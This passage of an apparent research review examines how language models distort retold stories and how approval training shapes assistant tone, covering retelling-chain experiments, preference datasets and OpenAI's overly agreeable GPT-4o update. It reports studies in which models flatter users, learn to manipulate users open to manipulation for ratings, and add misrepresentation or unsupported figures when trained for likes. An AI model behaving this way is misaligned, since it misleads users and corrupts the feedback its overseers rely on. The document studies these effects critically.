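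The result for positivity fits the inheritance hypothesis best. If approval training had pushed these models strongly toward reassurance or toward bad news, their texts should have settled at a different level of positivity. But the test is crude. The software scores how positive or negative the words are, so a summary that opens with the solvent can get the same score as one that opens with the clean tap water. The comparison also covers only two models, both several years old.

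"Instruct" models also receive more than approval training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examines how similar a model's answers to open-ended questions are after training on example answers, after training on ranked answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, before the model had seen any rankings. A difference between a base model and its Instruct version could likewise come from the example answers alone.

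### A hundred retellings by Gemini

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and ran each starting text through 100 separate chains of 100 steps. In the prompt, they told the model that the text came from an AI agent and asked it to share the important parts with the next agent.

One text was a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. By the end, the article was about 50 words long and kept an average of 8.8 of the 26 details that the researchers tracked. Most of the other details disappeared within 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, and the vote count in 30%. Hedges and attributed claims survived least well, and half were gone after one step.

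A story can become more alarming when it loses hedges and sources, even if the model adds nothing. In the original article, a councilman who voted against the plan calls the timeline unrealistic and warns of overruns, pointing to a parks project that went 40% over budget. In a final version that the researchers later showed to readers, the councilman is gone and his opinion has become a statement of fact that the project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delays and overruns of up to 40%. In a story about contaminated wells, a neighbour's suspicion about the director's brother-in-law could come to be presented as fact in the same way.

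That is a single example, but Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the AI browsers' one-step summaries. They read 70 articles that expressed no fear but received fearful summaries from all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles that received negative summaries from all three. The summaries condensed an article's doubts and criticism and dropped most of the context that softened them, but rarely contained anything made up.

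The Gemini chains produced an especially clear attractor for certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from extremely hesitant to absurdly confident. Their certainty scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The gap between the hesitant half and the confident half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. That implies a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength, as Perez and colleagues define it, of about 0.92.

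Disagreement also faded in the retellings. On average, fewer than one of the three views in a text on data privacy survived, and the text often became a list of "trade-offs" not attributed to anyone. When four arguments about a policy shared a text, the model kept 25% of the key terms from the two that people find most persuasive and 14% from the other two. Arguments for and against survived about equally. The gap between more and less persuasive arguments mostly closed when each argument was retold in its own chains, so much of the selection depended on competition for space. The same could be true of the gossip in ChatGPT's summaries.

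### What happened to emotion

For the emotional experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle, ranging in intensity from a flat announcement to one mostly in exclamations. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated the intensity of the retellings from 1 to 7. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a post that had started out mild. All five lost intensity, but with only one post at each level, the unexpected final order may just reflect the wording.

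The model toned things down and also added details that were not in the original. In one chain, it turned the flat announcement into a briefing about a "user" in the "Immersion" phase of starting a new job, who insisted on housing near a light rail line.

Five more posts told the same story with different emotions. The judge picked the main emotion in each retelling from a list of anger, anxiety, disgust, joy and hope. The table shows how often it still picked the original emotion after 100 retellings, and after a final step in which Gemini wrote for a human.

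| Emotion of the original post | After 100 retellings | After the step for a human reader | Most common replacement at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% | Hope (55%) |
| Anger | 94% | 59% | Hope (37%) |
| Joy | 89% | 92% | – |
| Hope | 32% | 24% | Joy (76%) |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% | – |

In the table, anxiety and anger survived at least as well as joy up to the hundredth step, which suggests that threats and bad news hold up fairly well until then. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that simple emotions survive while complex ones, such as hope and disgust, do not. The posts suggest a different explanation. The anxious writer worries about failing and ending up alone, and the angry one says the company forced them out. A summary that keeps those statements keeps the emotion too. The disgusted writer calls the old workplace vile in half a dozen ways, but the news in the post is that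 they are "finally escaping" to a new job. Without the insults, the story is hopeful. Disgust may therefore have disappeared because this post expressed it almost entirely in adjectives.

The judge also had no neutral option, so it had to give one of the five labels even to a flat report of a move to Seattle. Hope seems a likely label for news about a new job, which could explain part of the shift from disgust to hope. At step 100, the judge labeled 61% of the disgusted post's retellings as hope. The forced choice could also explain why hope so often became joy, since the two differ little in a short, cheerful text.

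The label can survive even when much of the feeling is lost. In the intensity experiment, a post full of capital letters and tears ended as a note that the user felt "high excitement and significant anxiety", which names the emotions accurately but barely conveys them.

### The last step

The final step changed the result more than the previous hundred steps had. Gemini was now prompted to share the text with a human reader, in one version. Anxiety remained the main emotion in only 27% of the texts, and most of the others had become hopeful. Anger fell from 94% to 59%, and hope was again the usual replacement. Joy was unaffected.

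The missing neutral option can't explain this, because the judge also rated how positive each text was on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. After the step for a human reader, retellings of the anxious post averaged 5.14, well above neutral. Those of the disgusted post averaged 5.93 and those of the angry post 3.67. For the anxious retellings just before that step, the paper gives 2.05 in one table and 2.55 in another, and for the disgusted retellings it gives both 4.09 and 4.93. The rating for the anxious retellings therefore rose by either 3.1 or 2.6 points, a large increase either way.

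An average of 8.7 details from the library article remained before the step for a human and 8.8 after it. Gemini seems to have changed the emotional tone but left the information much as it was.

This is the strongest evidence for redirection in any of the chain experiments. An assistant's answers are usually read by people, so what a model writes for people matters more than what it passes to other models. Ghafouri and Ferrara think that mentioning a human reader triggers the model's training to be helpful, and that the model treats "helpful" as "positive". If they're right, a resident who asks about the contaminated wells might get a hopeful account from a model that would have passed the worry on to another model.

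There are other explanations, though. The last prompt changed the audience but also dropped the request for the important parts. By then, agents had passed the texts to one another for a hundred steps, and at least some of the texts described "the user" in the third person. Gemini may sometimes have taken the human reader to be that user and offered encouragement, a natural reply to someone panicking about a move.

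A model could also have learned from people to soften bad news. In Nicolas Fay's experiment, speakers favoured negative content only when the listener was absent, so the text that models learn from may already be gentler when it addresses someone directly. If so, a model would turn anxiety into hope for a human reader even without approval training.

A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. A model would retell the original anxious posts once, with prompts that differ only in whether the next reader is a person or a program. Both prompts would be tested on the model before and after approval training, with worked examples to show the version without approval training what to do. If only the approval-trained version wrote more hopeful retellings for people, the training would be responsible. The experiment would need dozens of posts for each emotion, because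 one post cannot represent anxiety, just as one story could not represent bad news in the human chains.

### What readers thought of the results

Ghafouri and Ferrara also recruited about 200 people for each of their five topics. Some read an original text, and others read a version that had gone through both 100 retellings and the step for a human reader.

Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold one. (A table in the paper gives the first group's score as 3.49 out of 4, or 87%, but this is probably a slip, because the text gives 3.49 as their rating of how informative the article was.) The retold article doesn't mention the new jobs or the councilman, so this isn't a test of memory in the usual sense. On the questions about those two details, only 2% and 1% of its readers gave the answer counted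 as correct. Readers who answered the jobs question with "This information was not provided" were marked wrong, even though that was true of the article they had read.

Readers found both retold health texts more credible than the originals and trusted them more. Credibility ratings rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for the hesitant text on sweeteners and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the overconfident text. But the researchers had written the originals to be extreme, and one described its claims as "irrefutable fact", so almost any moderate version would have seemed more credible. Retelling a competent article would be a fairer test.

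Readers rated personal posts and debates lower after retelling. The flat career announcement's rating for sounding genuine fell from 5.25 to 3.72, and the most intense version's fell from 6.02 to 4.74. Readers were also less willing to "like" either post. Ratings of how fairly a text about a controversial campus speaker presented both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46, although support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. People who read the retold version rated safety as a more important consideration (4.43 out of 5, against 4.00 for the original), even though that version only lists safety alongside free expression, educational value and reputation.

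If raters react as these readers did, training on their approval could reward a calm, moderately confident tone in factual answers and penalize it in personal ones. That would fit the warmer tone that training on hearts gave Meta's chatbot. The experiment shows that Gemini makes the anxious post hopeful when retelling it for people, but it doesn't show that people prefer the hopeful version, because readers never saw the two side by side.

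### Why the studies disagree

ChatGPT favoured threats and bad news in 2023. In the chains run by Perez and colleagues, positivity barely changed or rose, and Gemini muted nearly every emotion and then made the anxious texts hopeful. The age of the model might explain the difference, because developers have done much more approval training since January 2023. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) offers a mechanism in which summaries become more accurate but lose their emotional markers as reinforcement learning from human feedback proceeds. For example, a later version of a model uses a neutral factual sentence for a situation that an earlier version called "deeply concerning". If so, a modern assistant would start from a flatter tone than ChatGPT did in 2023.

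But no one has given an old and a new model the same stories with the same prompt, and the studies differ in many other ways, most of all in what they measured. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara rated the feeling of the whole text. A summary can keep every danger in a story but drop the alarmed tone. For example, "The strap can cause sprained ankles" states a threat in flat language, so it would count as a surviving detail but score almost nothing for emotional intensity. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model. The library article suggests that they are, since its retelling sounds like a calm business report but consists largely of risks.

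*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reaches a similar conclusion. In that study, 1,068 people rated the overall emotion of retellings by humans and by ChatGPT, and the emotion stayed stable. The ratings covered both the details the retellers kept and the many they invented. The paper proposes that people and ChatGPT may both keep negative and social details while adding new material that maintains the emotional balance. Counting only the surviving details would miss these additions.

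One-step studies suggest that the choice of material also matters. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, most of the models changed the framing of about 15% of the texts they summarized, but one small model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, did so for 34.5%. The models tended to play down praise in Amazon product reviews, but their changes to news interviews had no clear direction. Researchers who tested only reviews might have concluded that models generally make texts more negative.

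The prompts also affect the results. ChatGPT was allowed to omit information, so its chains were bound to show selection. Perez and colleagues found stability when models rephrased a text, but they had told the models not to change its meaning. Gemini had to pick out the "important parts" for another machine, and feelings may not have counted as important. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which covers repeated translation, found that a restrictive prompt and a lower temperature (a setting that makes a model's word choices less random) both reduce distortion. Perez and colleagues similarly found that a higher temperature strengthened attractors in the more constrained tasks.

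### When the instructions create the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes a general case against trusting such experiments. It audits 576 simulations, from 350 papers, in which language models act out social situations. PIMMUR stands for six requirements, including that the instructions shouldn't dictate the outcome and that the model shouldn't recognize the experiment. Six recent models judged the instructions and found that 50.6% steered the outcome. Their verdicts varied widely, with GPT-5.6 accepting only 28% of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash accepting 73%. The 50.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate, especially since the models' agreement with human verdicts on 33 simulations was moderate at best.

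The audit's own telephone game is more persuasive than its statistics. An earlier study had passed messages along a chain of 15 agents, telling each to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", and reported that the messages held up well. When the auditors removed that phrase, the messages lost their resemblance to the original significantly faster. A few words in the prompt had produced the accuracy that the study reported as a property of the models. The auditors also found no significant difference between asking for inaccuracy and giving no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two are the same, since a larger experiment might well find a difference.

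None of the prompts in the three main chain studies is that blatant. Nobody told ChatGPT to keep the gossip or Gemini to be hopeful. The audit does criticise Perez and colleagues for having agents paraphrase texts without any memory in which a story could mix with their existing beliefs. That is a serious objection to treating the chains as a model of human rumour, but it matters much less for a study of assistants, which often handle pasted text without any memory of where it came from.

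The requirement that models not recognize the experiment is more troublesome. When the auditors showed the six models the instructions from all the studies, the models identified a study's purpose in 65.2% of cases. In a smaller pilot with older models, the figure was 50.8%. The stories Acerbi and Stubbersfield used are in published papers, as is the finding that ChatGPT behaved like people, so a current model may have been trained on both. If it now favoured the man with the cold over the upgrade to business class, it might be showing a bias or reproducing the known result.

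### Newer chains, and attractors people don't share

Recent chain studies have mostly measured things other than the amount of threat or gossip in a text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) follows texts through repeated paraphrase and translation and measures changes in wording and meaning. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) examines information loss in chains of agents that hand work to each other. It cites one study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five handovers, and finds that the effect of a message's format depends on how capable the model is. If capability also matters when models retell stories, results from the small models of 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to current ones.

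Chains of creative writing suggest that models also drift toward themes of their own. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), people and models repeatedly rewrote stories. The human chains stayed close to the original storyline, while the model chains kept converging on certain themes, such as space. Space is not among the content biases that psychologists have found in people, and nothing suggests that the starting stories prompted it. An assistant could therefore drift toward a kind of story that neither its users nor its raters particularly wanted to hear.

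In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and a set of AI agents planned, wrote, reviewed and revised stories in six-stage chains. Independent raters judged the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were also more alike. People tended to remove or transform the previous writer's work, while the agents kept it and elaborated on it. When one person planned the story and AI agents did the rest, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied, and the added variety lasted through all the later stages.

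The raters in that experiment judged individual stories, and they rated those from the AI chains higher. Comparisons in approval training work the same way, because a rater judges the answers to one prompt and doesn't see the thousands of similar answers that other users receive. The same ending or theme can therefore spread through a model's answers without lowering the rating of any one of them.

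## Preference data and training experiments: what approval rewards

Approval training starts from individual judgments like these, and several large collections of them are public. Each record contains a prompt, two or more answers, and someone's choice between them. Researchers can look for traits that the chosen answers share without seeing any company's reward model. They can also train small models on an audience's choices and see how the models change.

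### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers suspected early on that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in comparisons. But users are often right, and in those cases it is reasonable to prefer answers that agree with them.

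In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the conversations in which the user made a claim. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who ask their own questions on a public website and compare answers, usually from two different models. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time.

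A language model gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority label 92% of the time on 299 examples that three of the researchers labelled by hand. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, without ties |
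|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, which is a fair description of what people want, but it could still be a strong training signal. If a reward model learned exactly the 59 to 41 preference and the answers differed in no other way, the formulas of Shapira and colleagues imply that a trait found in 30% of answers would rise to 38% at a pressure of 1 and about 94% at a pressure of 10. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures show only how large an effect a mild preference can have.

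The paper also concludes that raters favour agreement mostly where it is appropriate, but the Chatbot Arena data fit that conclusion poorly. When users there made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer was preferred 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When they made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The gap was also larger at high stakes than at low stakes in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points against 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 against 12.5).

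Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which is where Shapira and colleagues expected sycophancy to be worst. But Community Alignment's annotators also start their own conversations, so judging answers to one's own questions can't be the whole explanation. Community Alignment's four candidate answers all come from one model, and in most pairs both answers are equally agreeable, so annotators seldom have a more agreeable one to choose. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to a thumbs-up button.

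*ELEPHANT* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, defines sycophancy more broadly, to include emotional validation, moral endorsement, indirect language, indirect suggestions and acceptance of the user's framing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng's team found slightly more of it in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets.

### Flattering advice, and whether people notice it

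In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng's team also studied how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. This is fairly direct evidence that people approve of agreement about their own conduct, but someone who wants a summary of a news story usually has much less need for support.

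In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that researchers rarely measure how people perceive sycophantic answers, and none of the studies they reviewed did so. Typical tests give the model an invented user biography, or ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and count how often the model gives in. They argue that researchers should use a term such as "agreeableness bias" rather than "sycophancy" for studies without human participants, because flattery is an attempt to win someone's favour.

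*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users. Some users caught the assistant's flattery by pitching it deliberately weak business ideas or by giving a competitor the same prompt. Many found the praise irritating, but some who were lonely or coping with trauma wanted it. The team found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample probably misses users who took the praise at face value.

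Drift may not depend much on whether raters notice flattery. A rater who finds an agreeable answer clear and well informed rewards agreement as much as one who enjoys the compliment. Noticing matters more for whether the problem corrects itself, because users who recognize flattery and dislike it can vote against it.

### What else wins comparisons

Most studies of preference data test traits that the researchers chose beforehand. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the traits, in four steps:

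1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active in any pair.
3. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words.
4. A regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

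They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists features related to agreement, reassurance, neutrality or certainty. In PRISM, annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The Reddit data are comments written by people, with approval measured by upvotes.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
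|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits criticism | +12% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions | −8% |
| PRISM | No opinion at all on a controversial topic | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection | −14% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10% |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8% |

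Optimistic framing is the closest of these to reassurance. Raters favored it in Community Alignment, the dataset where they showed almost no preference for agreement, so raters can like good news without caring whether an answer agrees with them.

Movva and colleagues also found that answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms did worse in Community Alignment but better on Reddit. One possible reason is that Reddit's upvotes come largely from onlookers, who may enjoy blunt criticism of somebody else. That would fit the field data, in which people seemed to reward different things in public and in private. But the Reddit answers were written by humans and cover different subjects, which could also explain the difference.

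These are correlations, and they can mislead. Answers in Community Alignment that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34% lower win rate, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to the question. One user wanted an outfit for a formal event and got advice on eco-friendly fashion. Raters may have disliked talk of harms for the same reason, in which case they might not object to it in a summary about contaminated wells, where the harm is the subject.

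The dislike of uncertainty could push the wells story either way, because "The tap water is safe" and "The company poisoned the wells" are both more definite than an accurate account of what the tests found. Lambert describes another bias that could matter here, in which raters give disproportionate weight to the beginning of an answer. They would probably react more strongly to the solvent or the family tie if the summary opened with it.

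A reward model can also exaggerate what it learns from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this with pairs of answers altered to differ in a particular feature. If the reward model's preferences follow the feature more closely than people's do, it may have turned a weak pattern in its training data into a strong one. A small human preference for cheerful summaries could grow this way before the assistant's own training began.

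### A liking for typical text

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters also favour text because it is familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a reason models give less varied answers after approval training.

The earlier formula for the best distribution of answers shows how this would work. Suppose an answer's score is its merit r plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base policy. With β again standing for pressure, the distribution becomes

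π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The exponent is greater than 1, so common answers become more common even when all the answers are equally good. If a model has two possible endings for a story, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α is 0.5, the more common ending rises to 65% at a pressure of 1 and 92% at a pressure of 10.

Raters could therefore amplify a content bias without caring about the content. If the base policy usually opens with the solvent or ends on a comforting note, raters' preference for familiar text would make it do so more often. Pure inheritance, in which training leaves the base policy's leanings unchanged, looks less likely if typicality bias is strong.

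Raters' tastes probably don't account for all the lost variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should have chosen evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls produced the same option. The paper links this to post-training aimed at following instructions. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found that answers can also become very similar before a model is trained on any rankings.

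### What nobody counted

None of these studies was designed to measure whether raters prefer answers with more threats, gossip or stereotypes. Sharma's, Cheng's and Bhattacharjee's teams measured forms of agreement, and Zhang's measured familiarity. Movva and colleagues come closest to measuring negativity, with features for optimistic framing and emphasis on harms, but neither feature distinguishes reporting bad news from having a critical attitude. The central gap in the evidence is that these studies don't test whether raters share the tastes of people who retell stories, which amplification depends on.

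Movva and colleagues took 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset and had a language model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given feature, repeating this for a dozen features. The same procedure would work for "mentions a danger" or "describes someone's private conduct". If the two answers differed on such a feature in one pair in twenty, each dataset would provide 500 useful comparisons, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 56 to 44.

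However many votes a dataset has, it can show whether raters favor gossip only if, in some of its pairs, one answer contains more gossip than the other.

### Training for customers, votes and likes

A training experiment can show how an audience's approval changes a model, including in ways nobody thought to look for in the preference data. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, whom the models learned to manipulate into giving good ratings. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. Even if a trait goes from never to always appearing for 2% of users, its overall rate rises by only two percentage points. An assistant could become more alarming for frightened residents while its summaries barely changed on average.

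El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: selling products, winning votes and getting likes. For the likes task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it, with instructions to get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty readers, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, picked the post they would like. The model then trained on the winner. In a second version, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

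The trained models usually beat their untrained versions more often than they lost to them, with a highest win rate of 57.5%. The table shows how often another language model detected unwanted behaviour before and after the second version of the training. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The last column gives the average change in unwanted behaviour with these readers, relative to the starting rate, across both models and both versions of the training.

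| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Average change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19.3% |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18.0% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −5.7% |

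The paper's most striking number is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, while Llama's rate fell. The results for populism and misrepresentation are more dependable because they increased on average with both audiences.

Populism is also the closest of these behaviours to a human content bias. Before training, one statement described the candidate as a "defender of our Constitution". After training, it contained a warning about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which adds a threat and an enemy. Rathje and colleagues found that posts about political opponents did especially well on social media, so a shift in this direction is plausible. But El and Zou tested for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and did not measure threat or negativity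 as such.

In a check of one result with real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Only 38 people made those choices, about 24 each, so the result is less certain than it would be if all 925 choices were independent. The votes and likes all came from GPT-4o-mini, itself an assistant, whose estimate of what people like may reflect its own training.

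The likes task closely resembles the example of the wells, since both start with a news article and produce a short text that readers reward. Scoring such posts for danger, bad news and gossip before and after training would directly test whether training amplifies them. The test would also need little compute, since one training run took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor. Using human readers would make it much more convincing.

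### Kindly worded criteria and user profiles

Developers also use AI judges that score answers against written criteria, as Reflection did for Beam. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such criteria can produce sycophancy by accident. They selected 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Another model then wrote the criteria from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

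The team trained a small Llama model with each value emphasized, and again with its opposite emphasized. After 1,000 steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained toward the opposites. Inappropriate agreement was higher with the value emphasized for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing, from 1.1 percentage points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 2.95 at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, however, it was higher for some and lower for others. The experiment shows that a well-meant criterion can reward agreement, but not how often this happens in practice.

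The study's largest increase in inappropriate agreement came without any training, when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. The average increase across 14 models was 7.0 points. Every model showed an increase, including 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the figures don't estimate how often this happens to real users.

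If a company adds a memory of each user to its assistant when it releases a new version, the memory could therefore make the assistant more agreeable without any drift, and observers might blame approval training.

### Summaries that lose emotional range

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* measures a trait close to negativity in models before and after preference training. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B summarize Reddit posts and news articles, and the paper measures how widely the summaries' sentiment scores vary. A lower variance means fewer strongly positive or negative summaries. PPO is the reinforcement learning method described earlier. DPO, or direct preference optimization, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the table, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

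| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The paper summarizes the loss under PPO as 30% to 40%, although its figures range from 12% to 65%. A bigger problem is that the variance falls further below its starting value of 0.210 as the penalty for moving away from the starting model increases. A higher penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point.

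According to the paper, the penalty suppresses emotional words because they are rare. But the penalty depends on how much a word's probability has changed, so a word that was rare before training and stays equally rare incurs no penalty. Shapira and colleagues proved that a trait can move one way under weak pressure and back again under strong pressure, so the result might arise because the variance dips at first and then recovers as the pressure increases. In that case, a high enough penalty would bring the variance back toward 0.210, but the paper doesn't test penalties that high. An error in the training code or the measurement could also explain the pattern.

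The paper also attributes about 82% of the suppression to the penalty. But in its table, the positive and negative shares for each part of the training objective add up to 1, so the 82% seems to be the negative share of the penalty's own influence, not the penalty's share of all suppression. Two months earlier, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) put the penalty's share at 62% with a nearly identical set-up.

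The claim that preference training flattens summaries is more believable than this explanation for it. Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and also found the ones written after training more neutral, with an average rating of 2.1, down from 3.4 before training. But the lower variance doesn't show which tone disappeared, since a summarizer that stopped writing alarming summaries and one that stopped writing enthusiastic ones could get the same score.

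If summarizers generally flatten emotion, texts should become neutral more often than they stop being neutral. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 21.86% of cases. It apparently draws on the same experiments as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. With GPT-3.5, 11.3% of product reviews became neutral and 3.1% stopped being neutral. For news interviews, the figures were 13.1% and 11.5%, so there was hardly any net shift toward neutral.

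Reviews are probably less often neutral to begin with, so more of them can move toward neutral. Alessa and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their figures can't show what preference training contributed, and all of those models are now old.

### Redirection, with a large gap

These data favour redirection over the other two hypotheses, mainly because people tended to reward agreement. Raters in two of the three datasets chose the more agreeable answer more often, and people rated flattering advice highly even when it made them less willing to repair a relationship. OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too agreeable, which is consistent with redirection. The evidence for reassurance is weaker because it comes largely from one feature in one dataset, and the best evidence for neutrality comes from a paper with serious problems. None of these studies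 measured neat endings.

Researchers have not looked for amplification of threats and gossip, so it remains possible. The hints of it come from onlookers' upvotes and simulated voters, whose approval is more public than a private rating. An assistant trained to write posts that get likes might therefore drift toward conflict, while one trained on its own users' ratings drifts toward agreeing with them.

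Inheritance is the hardest to judge from these sources. Preference data show which answers people choose, but not what a model would have written before it was trained on those choices. If training applied a preference for calm summaries only weakly, the model would also keep most of an inherited tendency to emphasize danger.

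## Deployed assistants: incidents and the stories they write

Experiments on small models show how training on approval can change an assistant, but outsiders depend heavily on what companies publish to learn what has happened to the assistants people actually use. OpenAI has described two cases in some detail. In April 2025, it released a ChatGPT update that was overly agreeable. Over the following year, its models began mentioning goblins frequently in their answers, which the company traced to a reward for a playful personality.

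### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It adjusted the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had 500 million weekly users. It admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

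In a longer, more specific account published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

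Even a modest change in the mix of rewards could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.0 higher. If thumbs make up a share w of the total reward, the flattering answer's advantage is

−0.5 · (1 − w) + 1.0 · w = 1.5w − 0.5

When w is 30%, the advantage is −0.05, so training slightly discourages flattery. Raising w to 40% changes the advantage to +0.10, so training encourages flattery instead. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights or scores.

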